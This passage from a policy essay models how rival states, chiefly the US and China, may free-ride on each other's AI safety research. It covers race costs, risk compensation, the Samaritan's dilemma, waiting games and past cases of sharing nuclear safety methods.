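AI systems that can do research may remove the need for absorptive capacity. If a state can give its rival's paper to an AI system and get back working code, adapted to its own models and tested on them, it hardly needs researchers who understand the method. This follows from Cohen and Levinthal's theory, in which a company's research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity when the company can use outside knowledge without expertise. The third premise would then hold again, and the original illustration would be the right one.

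The same systems would make a state's own research cheaper. Suppose AI makes learning effortless (β = 1) and halves the cost of a unit of research, which raises L/c from 10 to 20. Each state would do 3.00 units of research if nothing spilled over, but when it can use all of its rival's findings it does 1.50, and the risk is 5%. In the earlier case, where learning took work and research cost twice as much, each state did 1.60 units and the risk was 5.5%. The states would be about as safe as before and would spend less than half as much, but free-riding would be stronger.

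Some methods are more likely than others to be easy to learn. An AI system can reproduce a method that a paper describes fully, but it can recover details the paper leaves out only by experimenting, which takes computing power and access to a model. AI may also make the field move faster. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company needs a larger staff to keep up when a field advances quickly. A state that relied on AI to follow the literature would still need to decide which of many new methods to trust.

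That judgment matters more between rival states than between companies in most markets. A state that adopts a rival's safety method has to worry that the method is flawed, perhaps deliberately. It can have its own AI system check the method, but then the state's confidence depends on that system's reliability, which is one of the things safety research is meant to establish. A cautious government would probably keep some researchers who could check the AI's answer independently.

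## How a race changes the incentive to do safety research

So far, the two states in the illustration have cared only about accidents and the cost of research. The United States and China also care about which of them is ahead. The fourth premise of the free-riding argument is that their race gives them no additional reason to do the safety research they are tempted to skip when they can use a rival's findings.

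A race can affect safety research in three ways. A state has more reason to move people and computers from safety research to work that helps it win. It may also become reluctant to produce findings that its rival will use, because a safer system is often a more useful one. And a state that learns to make its systems safer may respond by deploying more powerful ones, which offsets some of the safety gain.

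### The cost of slowing down

The race cost, ρ (rho), is the competitive advantage a state gives up by moving a unit of resources from capability to safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if every party placed enormous value on being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the race would probably divert time and resources from safety research.

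Safety research does not always set a state back in a race. A racing state still has strong reason to do research that also improves its product, such as RLHF, or that shows why its drones crash. A race therefore probably changes the mix of safety research as well as the amount, shifting it toward work that makes systems dependable in everyday use and away from work that only prevents rare disasters. The fourth premise looks true for disaster prevention but false for dependability research.

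How much a state loses by slowing down also depends on its position. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. In the model, a state far behind tends to give up, while a state level with its rival can be somewhat cautious because it may still win with a version it understands well. If the two are hostile enough, the danger comes from a state that is behind but could still win by cutting corners on safety.

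*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar idea with people. Two players raced for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe moves gave players a larger immediate payoff and moved them ahead faster, but raised their own chance of a setback after winning or tying. As the title indicates, falling behind led players to make unsafe moves. The players did no research, so the result bears on ρ only indirectly, but it suggests that a government will find safety work hardest to do when it is behind.

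### When a safer rival is a stronger rival

The rival-benefit cost, κ (kappa), is the strategic loss a state suffers for each unit of its safety knowledge that the rival can use. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons because they fear mistakes such as civilian deaths and accidental escalation. If an American laboratory found a way to prevent most of those mistakes, and China obtained the method, the Chinese army might field weapons it had kept in storage.

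Some safety methods make a weapon less useful. The nuclear locks that the United States described to the Soviet Union can delay an authorized launch, because the operator has to wait for a code. For such methods, κ is small and may be negative. κ is probably largest for methods that make a system reliable, because unreliability often keeps a system out of service.

κ does nothing unless findings leak. A state whose safety research stays entirely at home bears the race cost but gives its rival no help.

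### The illustration with a race

Both costs fit into the earlier version of the illustration, in which a state can use its rival's findings without doing research of its own. State 1 now minimizes

L[e^(−S_1) + σe^(−S_2)] + (c + ρ + κβ)·r_1

Each unit of research costs c to carry out and ρ in the race. A fraction β of it reaches the rival, which costs a further κβ. The gains from a unit of research are the same as before, and state 1 stops when they equal this higher cost, so

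risk for each system = (c + ρ + κβ) / [L(1 + σβ)]

With ρ and κ at 0, this is the formula from before. A higher β now raises both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The risk falls if the bottom grows proportionally faster, which means that σ/(1 + σβ) must be greater than κ/(c + ρ + κβ). After cross-multiplying, the terms that contain β cancel, and the condition becomes

σ(c + ρ) > κ

If nothing leaks, state 1 does safety research until the last unit prevents accidents at home worth c + ρ, the cost of that unit. If the same unit also protected the rival's system, it would prevent just as many accidents there, which state 1 would value at σ(c + ρ). State 1 would also lose κ by helping its rival. When σ(c + ρ) is greater than κ, state 1 gains from its rival's use of its findings, so leaks give it more reason to do the research. When σ(c + ρ) is less than κ, leaks discourage it. This condition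 does not depend on β, so more spillover either always lowers the risk or always raises it.

The table uses L = 10, c = 1 and σ = 1. All the numbers are assumptions, not estimates for any real pair of states.

| ρ | κ | Risk at β = 0 | Risk at β = 1 | Research per state at β = 0 | Research per state at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 5% | 2.30 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.30 | 1.15 |
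| 0 | 2 | 10% | 15% | 2.30 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 10% | 1.61 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 15% | 1.61 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 20% | 1.61 | 0.80 |

When ρ is 0, full spillover no longer lowers the risk if κ is 1, and it raises the risk from 10% to 15% if κ is 2. With κ at 2, both states would be safer if they kept their laboratories closed, which never happened in the illustration without a race.

A race reduces safety research even when there is nothing to free-ride on. With no spillover (β = 0), a race cost of 1 cuts each state's research from 2.30 to 1.61 units and doubles the risk. Spillover then crowds out 0.46 units, compared with 0.80 without a race, because there is less research left to cut.

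A state's reluctance to help its rival is easier to mistake for free-riding. When κ is 2 and ρ is 0, full spillover cuts each state's research by 1.35 units. Free-riding would cause 0.80 of that cut even without a race, and the other 0.55 comes from reluctance to help the rival. Someone who saw only the two budgets could not separate these two causes, but they need different remedies. A joint fund would address the free-riding, but a state reluctant to help its rival would still object to the fund.

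A race also widens the gap between what states do and what would be best for the two together. Suppose that any advantage one state loses, the other gains. The loss and gain cancel in the joint total, so the best joint plan is the same as without a race. At full spillover, that plan has each state do 1.84 units of safety research, which leaves a risk of 2.5%. With ρ and κ both at 1, each state actually does 0.95 units, and the risk is 15%.

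### Hostility raises both costs

The table changes ρ and κ separately, but in practice they probably rise together, because a government desperate to win minds both slowing itself down (ρ) and helping its rival (κ). A higher κ makes the condition harder to meet, while a higher ρ makes it easier, because a race leaves both systems more dangerous and so makes each accident prevented abroad worth more.

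If the two costs are always equal and harm is fully shared, the condition becomes c + κ > κ, which always holds. Spillover then lowers the risk at any level of hostility, though by a smaller proportion as hostility grows. If only half the harm crosses the border, the condition holds only while κ is below 1. If κ grows twice as fast as ρ, the condition fails once ρ passes 1, even with fully shared harm. The ratio of the two costs therefore matters more than the level of hostility. That ratio is hard to estimate because a government can measure how many chips it has moved to safety work but not how much its published methods have helped a foreign army.

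A race may also change β. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. Secrecy would reduce free-riding, but whether it would reduce the danger depends on the same condition. In the row where ρ and κ are both 1, secrecy raises research from 0.95 to 1.61 units, but the risk still rises from 15% to 20%.

### Races in which each side makes its own safety

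Researchers have built formal models of AI races for more than a decade. Most of these models cover ρ in detail but include very little about spillover.

Much of this work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), which models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between them.

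In one example, two teams have enmity 1, each team's skill is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level. But the team already had a 50% chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same enmity, it is 80%. With two teams and enmity 0.5, both choose complete safety.

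Armstrong and colleagues also find that information makes the race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises to 67% whether each team learns only its own skill or both teams' skills. This information is about who is ahead, not how to make a system safe.

Safety in this model means caution, and a team chooses how much speed to give up for it. Competitors have nothing to copy, so β is in effect 0. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share technologies or discoveries, but as a way to build trust and reduce enmity. Their equations leave out the possibility that a team could read another's work and become safer without slowing down.

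*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer to modelling research spending. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Relative performance decides who wins, and each developer's own safety spending determines its chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone. The model also includes a "safety tax" that makes a more capable system more expensive to keep equally safe. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, cheaper computing for everyone improves safety only when a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by less than 1%. Otherwise, developers use the cheaper computing mainly to race.

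In Jensen and colleagues' model, a very large subsidy to one developer makes the race almost perfectly safe, because competitors can no longer keep up and the leader can win while being careful. A smaller subsidy can make the race less safe, since the competitor cuts corners to stay competitive. Helping the more safety-conscious developer typically makes the race safer only when the developers' attitudes to safety differ greatly. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

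In this model, one developer's safety spending doesn't make another's system safer. If it did, a subsidy to one would make both systems safer, and the unsubsidized developer might respond by cutting its own safety spending. Jensen and colleagues leave the sharing of useful insights between developers to future work. The illustration treats ρ as a fixed number, but in their model, how much a developer loses by slowing down depends on how far ahead it is, so a subsidy changes that loss.

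Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, more of it goes to speed and the danger rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so the company may as well try to win (quoted in Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

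The paper's abstract treats safety as the result of the resources each company sets aside and doesn't mention companies using one another's safety findings. That could matter for one of its policy conclusions, which the Harris School describes as follows: a company that convincingly commits to investing more in safety and moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. In the illustration, if one state commits to more safety research and its findings leak, the other does less of its own. These responses could both occur between the United States and China, because a promise to slow down eases the pressure on a rival, while a promise to publish more research gives the rival findings to rely on.

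### Races in which safety arrives from outside

In other models nobody pays for safety research at all. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that can each deploy AGI at any moment. The chance that the system is safe rises with the time that has passed, according to

chance of safety = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. A disaster costs both states the same amount.

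Tan finds that the size of the disaster doesn't affect whether a state would rather deploy first than let its rival do so. Suppose deployment costs 1, the winner takes everything, and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. A state that deploys gets half the system's value, minus 1, minus the expected cost of disaster. A state that lets its rival go first gets nothing but bears the same expected cost of disaster, so each state prefers to go first whenever the system is worth more than 2. If a disaster would cost 10, deployment has a positive expected value only when the system is worth more than 12. When the system is worth between 2 and 12, each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

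The argument depends on the rival deploying if the state does not. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

In Tan's model, safety grows with time and costs nothing, so neither state can free-ride. The model doesn't explain why λ is high or low. If states pay for the research, λ depends on their budgets, and free-riding would lower it. Tan also doesn't consider that spillover could weaken one of the motives for racing. A state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to the cost of disaster times the difference in safety. If disaster costs 10 and the state rates its own system at 60% and the rival's at 50%, this incentive is 1, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment.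 Safety methods that both sides can use would shrink the difference and therefore the incentive.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also treats safety progress as outside the competitors' control. Two companies choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, both face a risk of disaster. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, they can restrain themselves, with the leader pausing until the threshold or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that these results might also apply to the United States and China.

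Faster safety progress makes restraint more likely in this model because companies that stay at the threshold give up less speed. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as companies can. Free-riding cannot occur in the model because the threshold is the same for both companies and rises whatever they do. If they had to fund the research that raises it, each would gain from the other's spending, and free-riding would slow safety progress, making racing more likely.

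### Publishing capability findings

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines what happens when competitors publish capability findings rather than safety findings. Three American laboratories each develop their own systems through a dangerous period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each puts 5% of its computing power into safety. In a scenario with assumed figures, laboratories that race put 50% into capability research, finish the period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 6%.

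If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and there would be no prize for speed. They would also all work from the same frontier, so each laboratory would take into account all the danger its research adds, instead of only a third. In practice, as the paper notes, laboratories would publish late and keep some findings private.

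Publishing safety findings would not have this effect, because a laboratory could still win by being faster. The paper fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, so no laboratory can cut its safety work after reading a competitor's. It also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read whatever American laboratories published. The equivalent step for the United States and China would be for each to publish its most closely guarded findings.

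### When better safety leads to more danger

The models so far mostly describe how racing affects safety, but safety can also affect racing, through risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* traces the idea to a 1975 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman, which argued that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The notes suggest that RLHF may have had a similar effect, by making some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

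In a small model based on that essay, the effect occurs even without a rival. A developer with protection S chooses a capability level x. The chance that nothing goes wrong is e^(−x/S), so more protection allows more capability at the same risk. If nothing goes wrong, the developer gets x + v, where v is the value of a world without the new AI. A catastrophe is worth 0. The developer's best choice is x = S − v, or no AI at all if S is below v.

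With v = 1, a developer with S = 1 deploys nothing, so the risk is 0. With S = 2 it chooses x = 1 and the risk is 39%, and with S = 4 it chooses x = 3 and the risk is 53%. Better safety makes catastrophe more likely here because the technology was at first too dangerous to use. The essay compares this to aircraft, which would cause few deaths if they still crashed as often as the first prototypes, because nobody would fly in them.

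The risk falls again once capability reaches a limit. If x cannot exceed 3, a developer with S = 8 still chooses 3, and the risk drops to 31%. The essay suggests that flying became safer in this way, since passengers would gain little from a more reckless flight. It is hard to know how far AI is from such a limit, and companies keep finding uses for more capable models.

### Safety breakthroughs in a hostile race

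Competition adds to the temptation to free-ride. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds interactive models of AI competition, describes a breakthrough that makes AI systems cheaper to align and reaches every company and government. A company could keep its system's performance the same and be safer, but it could also accept the old level of risk and get more performance, and so could its competitors. In the group's safety-performance tradeoff model, which Robert Trager and four co-authors developed, this competition can use up the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

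In some cases the total risk ends up higher than if nobody had made the breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". This result requires the improvement to work equally at all levels of performance and a particular formula to decide who wins. In that model, it is more believable that only part of the gain is lost.

Risk also increases in Stafford and colleagues' model, but for a different reason. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. States gain knowledge at random over time, and a state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, called the enmity.

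In one example, the enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version has a 21% chance, neither state uses it, and they deploy the weaker version only if they draw level. Under the model's settings, the race then has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster. If a safety breakthrough cuts the most powerful version's risk to 16%, both states start using the strongest version they have, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%. Further safety progress lowers that chance, but even when the most powerful version's risk is down to 5% per deployment, the overall chance is about 5%, slightly higher than before the breakthrough.

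Part of this jump probably comes from the small number of choices, since a state with only a few versions to pick from can't become only slightly more reckless. The caveat from Modeling Cooperation concerns the other model, so it doesn't show how likely such reversals are here. The result still holds with more than two states, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Stafford and colleagues mention the rapid American switch from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

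Higher enmity makes safety research more likely to help. With enmity at 0.6, states use the most powerful version even when it is more dangerous, because losing is worse. A safety improvement is then more likely to reach states already using that version, making their deployments safer without tempting them to use a riskier one. But when competitors aren't yet using the riskiest technology, *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making it safer. Even so, higher enmity never lowers the overall chance of disaster in the model, and often raises it.

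This points the opposite way from the condition σ(c + ρ) > κ, under which a large κ makes spillover harmful. But κ affects how much research a hostile state is willing to do when its rival will benefit, while enmity in Stafford and colleagues' model affects what a state does with knowledge it already has. Neither state in that model spends resources to gain knowledge, and neither state's progress helps the other, so the model has no free-riding or spillover. Hostility could therefore leave two states with less safety research and make each finding more useful.

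The size of the effect is uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates that if safety research became 25% more productive and laboratories kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But laboratories would respond by raising the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance would fall only to 66%. Across several such improvements, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain, so safety work still helps a good deal in this scenario.

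### Free-riding and risk compensation compared

Free-riding and risk compensation can both leave two states at greater risk than the available safety knowledge would suggest, but they are separate processes, and *Notes on risk compensation* treats them that way. A state that compensates for risk may do as much safety research as before. If China published a major safety finding and the US safety budget then fell, that would be evidence that the finding had crowded out US research. If the budget stayed the same but the Pentagon fielded AI systems sooner, that would be evidence of risk compensation.

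The two can occur together. In the illustration without a race, full spillover cut the states' risk from 10% to 5%. If the states gave back 30% of that gain by deploying more powerful systems, the risk would be 6.5%. The 30% figure comes from a model of companies and only illustrates the scale.

Risk compensation can also weaken free-riding. In the basic illustration, a state with plenty of protection wants little more, so a rival's findings replace its own. But a state that uses protection to build more capability may always want more. In the small model above with v = 0, the developer always chooses x = S and its expected payoff is S/e, so each unit of protection is worth 0.37 however much a rival contributes. The rival's findings therefore don't reduce the developer's incentive to do its own research, and the risk stays at 63% however much research the two do. With v = 1, the next unit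 is worth 0.30 when S is 2 and 0.35 when S is 4, so a rival's findings increase the value of the developer's own research.

In these cases the race does offset free-riding, contrary to the fourth premise, because it gives a state a reason to keep funding safety research. But the state wants the research in order to go faster, and the research does little to protect its own citizens or its rival's. Once capability reaches a limit, each additional gain in protection is again worth less to a state than the last, and the state is again tempted to rely on its rival's research.

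## What happens when a rival expects to be given safety methods

The fifth premise of the free-riding argument is that each side sets its budget expecting to get the other's findings. That expectation may turn out to be wrong.

### Surprise gifts and expected gifts

Suppose a rival expects no help and does 2.30 units of safety research, which leaves a 10% risk of catastrophe. As before, an accident costs a state ten times as much as a unit of research. The leading state then unexpectedly hands over one unit of findings that the rival lacks. The rival has already done its own research, so the gift lowers the risk to 3.7%. If the rival had known about the gift when it set its budget, it would have done only 1.30 units, which would have saved it money but left the risk at 10%.

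If a lab shares its safety findings without warning, its rival can't have cut earlier research in anticipation. But once the rival has the findings, it has less reason to fund the next project, and it may start to expect more gifts.

Most governments are probably unsure whether help will come. Suppose the rival believes there is a probability p that it will receive 2.30 units after finishing its own research. Its best choice is then

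research = ln[10(1 − 0.9p)]

| Rival's estimate of the chance of a gift | Its own research | Risk if the gift comes | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.8% | 18% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 5.3% | 53% |
| 100% | 0 | 10% | 100% |

A 50% chance of being given safety methods cuts the rival's own safety research by only about a quarter, because the rival still has to protect itself in case it gets nothing. The average risk of catastrophe, weighted by the rival's estimate of that chance, is 10% in every row, but the risk if no gift arrives is higher the more confident the rival was of getting one. A rival that was 90% sure of a gift and did not get it faces a 53% risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would also harm the leader's country, the leader then has a strong reason to give the rival its methods after all.

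### The Samaritan's dilemma

*The Samaritan's Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2025; first published in 1975) analyzes a helper in this position. The helper gives money to someone in need, hoping that the recipient will then work, but the recipient takes the money and stays idle. If the helper refused, the recipient would eventually have to work, but the helper would first have to watch the recipient go hungry. A recipient who knows that the helper can't bear this has no reason to change. According to an article in ProMarket, Buchanan called the willingness to accept that short-term pain "strategic courage" and thought that people had largely lost it.

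Rival governments can face the dilemma without being charitable toward each other. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* notes that Buchanan assumed nothing about why the Samaritan helps, and shows that altruism alone does not produce the dilemma. The helper must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing back. Between rival states, fear of a cross-border accident can replace compassion, and κ, the strategic loss from each unit of knowledge the rival can use, can replace the dislike.

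Suppose accidents hurt both states equally (σ = 1) and the leader holds 2.30 units of safety knowledge, none of which the rival has. If the rival has done no research, sharing everything cuts the risk of a catastrophe in the rival state from 100% to 10% and lowers the leader's expected loss by 9.0. If the rival has done 2.30 units of research, sharing cuts the risk from 10% to 1% and lowers the leader's expected loss by only 0.9. Sharing reduces the leader's payoff by 2.30κ in either case. The leader therefore helps a rival that has done no research if κ is below 3.9, but helps one that has done 2.30 units only if κ is below 0.39.

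When κ is between these values, the leader helps only if the rival has done nothing. The table gives each state's total cost when κ is 1, counting research, expected accident losses and the leader's strategic loss.

| | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Rival does 2.30 units | Leader 5.70, rival 3.40 | Leader 4.30, rival 4.30 |
| Rival does nothing | Leader 6.60, rival 2.00 | Leader 13.30, rival 11.00 |

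A rival that does its own research gets no help and has a loss of 4.30, while one that does none gets help, ends up with the same 10% risk, and has a loss of 2.00. The leader would like to threaten never to help an idle rival, because a rival that believed the threat would do its own research and the leader's loss would fall from 6.60 to 4.30. But if the rival stays idle anyway, carrying out the threat raises the leader's loss from 6.60 to 13.30.

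Buchanan distinguished this "passive" form of the dilemma from an "active" one, in which the helper gives regardless of what the recipient does. The leader faces the active form when κ is below 0.39. The rival does no research in that case either, because it can count on being given the leader's methods.

These results assume that the leader gives everything or nothing. A leader that can choose the amount would stop giving when the next unit prevented less expected damage than κ. With κ at 2, it would give an idle rival 1.61 units, which leaves a 20% risk. The rival still does better by staying idle while κ is below 3.3. Above that, the leader gives so little that the rival prefers to do its own research, so the dilemma is weaker for a very hostile leader.

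The leader's refusal is hard to believe because the harm is shared. If only half the damage crosses the border, the range of κ in which the leader helps only an idle rival shrinks to between 0.20 and 1.95. If none of it does, the rival knows that the leader has no reason to help.

Doing no safety research is also risky for the rival, which loses 11.00 if the leader refuses to share its methods. A rival that was unsure of getting them would do some research as insurance. The dilemma is therefore strongest when the leader has shared methods with the rival before, or when the leader's officials keep saying in public how much they fear an accident abroad.

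### Waiting for the other side to discover first

In the Samaritan's dilemma, one state already has the knowledge. When neither has it, each may put off research in the hope that the other will make the discovery. Dasgupta (1988), in *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*, analyzed this possibility alongside the more familiar race to be first. Companies race because a patent rewards the first inventor, but if everyone can copy an invention cheaply as soon as it exists, a company may do better to wait for another to invent it.

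Suppose either state can find a safety method at a cost of 5, the other can then copy it for nothing, and each expects accident losses of 1 a year until one of them finds it. In an equilibrium where both states behave the same way, each does the research at a rate of about 20% a year. A state that waits another year loses 1 but has about a 20% chance of saving 5 because the other does the research first, so it is indifferent between waiting and paying. The discovery comes after 2.5 years on average. By then each state has lost an average of 2.5 to accidents, and each has an even chance of being the one that pays 5, so the average total cost to each is 5. Each could have done the research alone on the first day for the same amount, so on average the losses from waiting cancel out the savings from copying.

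Fear of an accident shortens the wait. If expected losses are 2 a year instead of 1, the average wait falls to 1.25 years, and if they are 10 a year it falls to three months. Two governments that see a danger as urgent therefore lose little time waiting. The greater risk is a danger that both take seriously but don't consider urgent.

When states differ in the benefits and costs of doing safety research, one may do it without waiting for the others. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) studies jobs that everyone wants done and nobody wants to do. If the situation can last forever, then for each member of the group there is an equilibrium in which that member volunteers immediately. If it has an end date, the only outcome is that the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost volunteers at once, other things being equal.

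For example, suppose the safety method will be useless in 20 years because a different kind of AI will have replaced today's. Without the method, state 1 loses 1 a year and state 2 loses 0.8. Paying 5 for the method stops being worthwhile for state 2 after 13.75 years and for state 1 after 15. If neither has paid by year 13.75, state 1 will, so state 2 has no reason to pay shortly before then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, so state 1 pays on the first day. Bilodeau and Slivinski find that people are also more likely to volunteer if they are impatient or have a long time horizon.

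This reasoning requires each government to know how much the other fears an accident and how cheaply it can do the research. Bilodeau and Slivinski describe an earlier model, by the economists Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff, in which people know only their own costs. People with higher costs wait longer, so the person who can do the job most cheaply eventually does it, but only after a delay. Rival states hide a good deal about their AI programs, so this model probably fits them better.

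Distrust reduces the incentive to wait for a rival's safety methods. A state that suspects a rival of planting flaws in its methods may prefer to develop its own despite the cost. Bilodeau and Slivinski note that people who would rather do a job themselves than leave it to someone else have no reason to wait, and may even hurry to do it first.

A waiting game can also look like steady but inadequate spending. Kwon's *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty* (2019) analyzes two players who can add any amount, at any time, to a shared stock that tends to shrink. One example is the goodwill created by generic advertising, as when Florida's orange juice campaigns also help importers. Safety knowledge also loses value as AI models change. A single owner would top up the stock immediately whenever it fell below a certain level, but two identical players may add to it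 only gradually. Without random shocks to the stock, an outsider may be unable to tell these two patterns apart. Differences between the players reduce the waste from this delay, because at least one of them then makes large, immediate contributions.

Rivals may also wait for each other to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits. Once the risk is high enough, each would stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news arrives late, each wants to confirm that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, and if it arrives very late, they may race until disaster comes. Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to the United States and China. Better information helps rivals stop racing, but it can also encourage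 them to wait for each other's discoveries, because a state that can quickly see and copy its rival's findings gains more by letting the rival go first.

### What happened when states shared nuclear safety methods

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical test, because one country's accident could kill people in another. When Americans debated whether to give the Soviet Union permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use, they weighed the danger of an unauthorized Soviet launch against the danger of revealing how American warheads worked.

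The description that Washington passed on could save Soviet engineers some thinking, but they still had to design, build and install the locks. The Soviet Union also had little reason to expect the gift, so it probably didn't hold back earlier work to wait for it. Soviet leaders had a strong reason of their own to pay for locks, because an officer who could fire a weapon without permission was a threat to Moscow as well as Washington. There is no sign that they cut their effort, but Soviet spending on warhead safety was secret, so a cut could have gone unnoticed.

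American help to Russia in the 1990s looks more like the Samaritan's dilemma. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia had warheads and bomb material but could not pay its guards properly. Through the Nunn-Lugar program and cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, the United States paid for storage sites, fences and systems for tracking nuclear material. It helped because Russian security was failing, just as the leader in the illustration helps only an idle rival.

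American officials worried that Russia would not maintain the equipment once American money stopped. In 2002 Congress told the Department of Energy to aim for a system that Russia alone would pay for by 2013. Russia ended most of the joint work at the end of 2014 and took over the cost. This suggests that the help had not made Russia permanently dependent, though Russia might have paid sooner without it. Russian budgets for almost everything fell in the 1990s, so a shortage of money could explain the low spending on nuclear security in those years. American inspectors also lost most of their access when the cooperation ended, so it is difficult to judge what Russia has done since.

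The United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons but withheld the most valuable technology, permissive action links, which lock a warhead against unauthorized use. In 2007 the New York Times reported that Washington had secretly spent almost $100 million on the effort, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and detection equipment. Washington considered sharing the links but decided against it, partly because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts help with the weapons of countries outside the recognized nuclear powers. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the warheads.

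Pakistan has said that it developed its own locks. If so, it did so without American help, which fits the idea that refusing help keeps a recipient investing. But its suspicions might have led it to build its own locks even if the United States had offered some. According to the same report, Pakistan was often unwilling to show American officials where or how it used the equipment, so the United States could not easily tell whether its gifts added to Pakistani security or replaced money Pakistan would have spent anyway.

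The US and Chinese governments cooperated mainly on civil nuclear technology. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer that was eager to learn about nuclear science, power, and civil safety and security. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training center outside Beijing, after both had invested substantially in it. Official cooperation has since broken down, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, but a Chinese agency still runs the center and hosted talks there between experts from both countries in July 2026. China paid for part of what it received and kept it going after official cooperation lapsed, which counts against complete free-riding. However, China also had its own reasons to spend, since it was building many nuclear power stations.

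*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety and security technology with rivals. Ding emphasizes the technology's complexity. A state can describe a simple device from a distance, but sharing a complex one takes close work between scientists, which requires trust. Ding studies why states share, so the findings reveal little about how recipients adjust their own spending. They do suggest that help with complex methods is rarely a surprise, because scientists on both sides have to work together first, which gives the recipient time to change its budget.

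None of these cases shows a recipient cutting its safety effort because it expected help, but none rules it out. A better test would compare the recipient's spending before and after it learned of the help with its spending on a similar problem for which nobody offered help. All four countries keep these figures secret. Nuclear locks may also be an easy case, since they give a government control over its own forces as well as preventing accidents.

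### How a leader can keep its rival investing

A leader that wants to share without encouraging its rival to stop investing can announce in advance exactly what it will share. If it promises only one unit of findings, a rival that believes the promise does 1.30 units itself. The promise therefore reduces the rival's own research by one unit, compared with 2.30 if the rival expects everything. A partial gift also makes it easier to refuse the rest. In the illustration, a leader that has given nothing will give an idle rival all 2.30 units whenever κ is below 3.9. After giving one unit, it will give the other 1.30 only if κ is below about 2.1, because the rival is already in less danger. The drawback is that keeping the promise may mean withholding a method that turns out to be urgently needed to prevent an accident that would also harm the leader.

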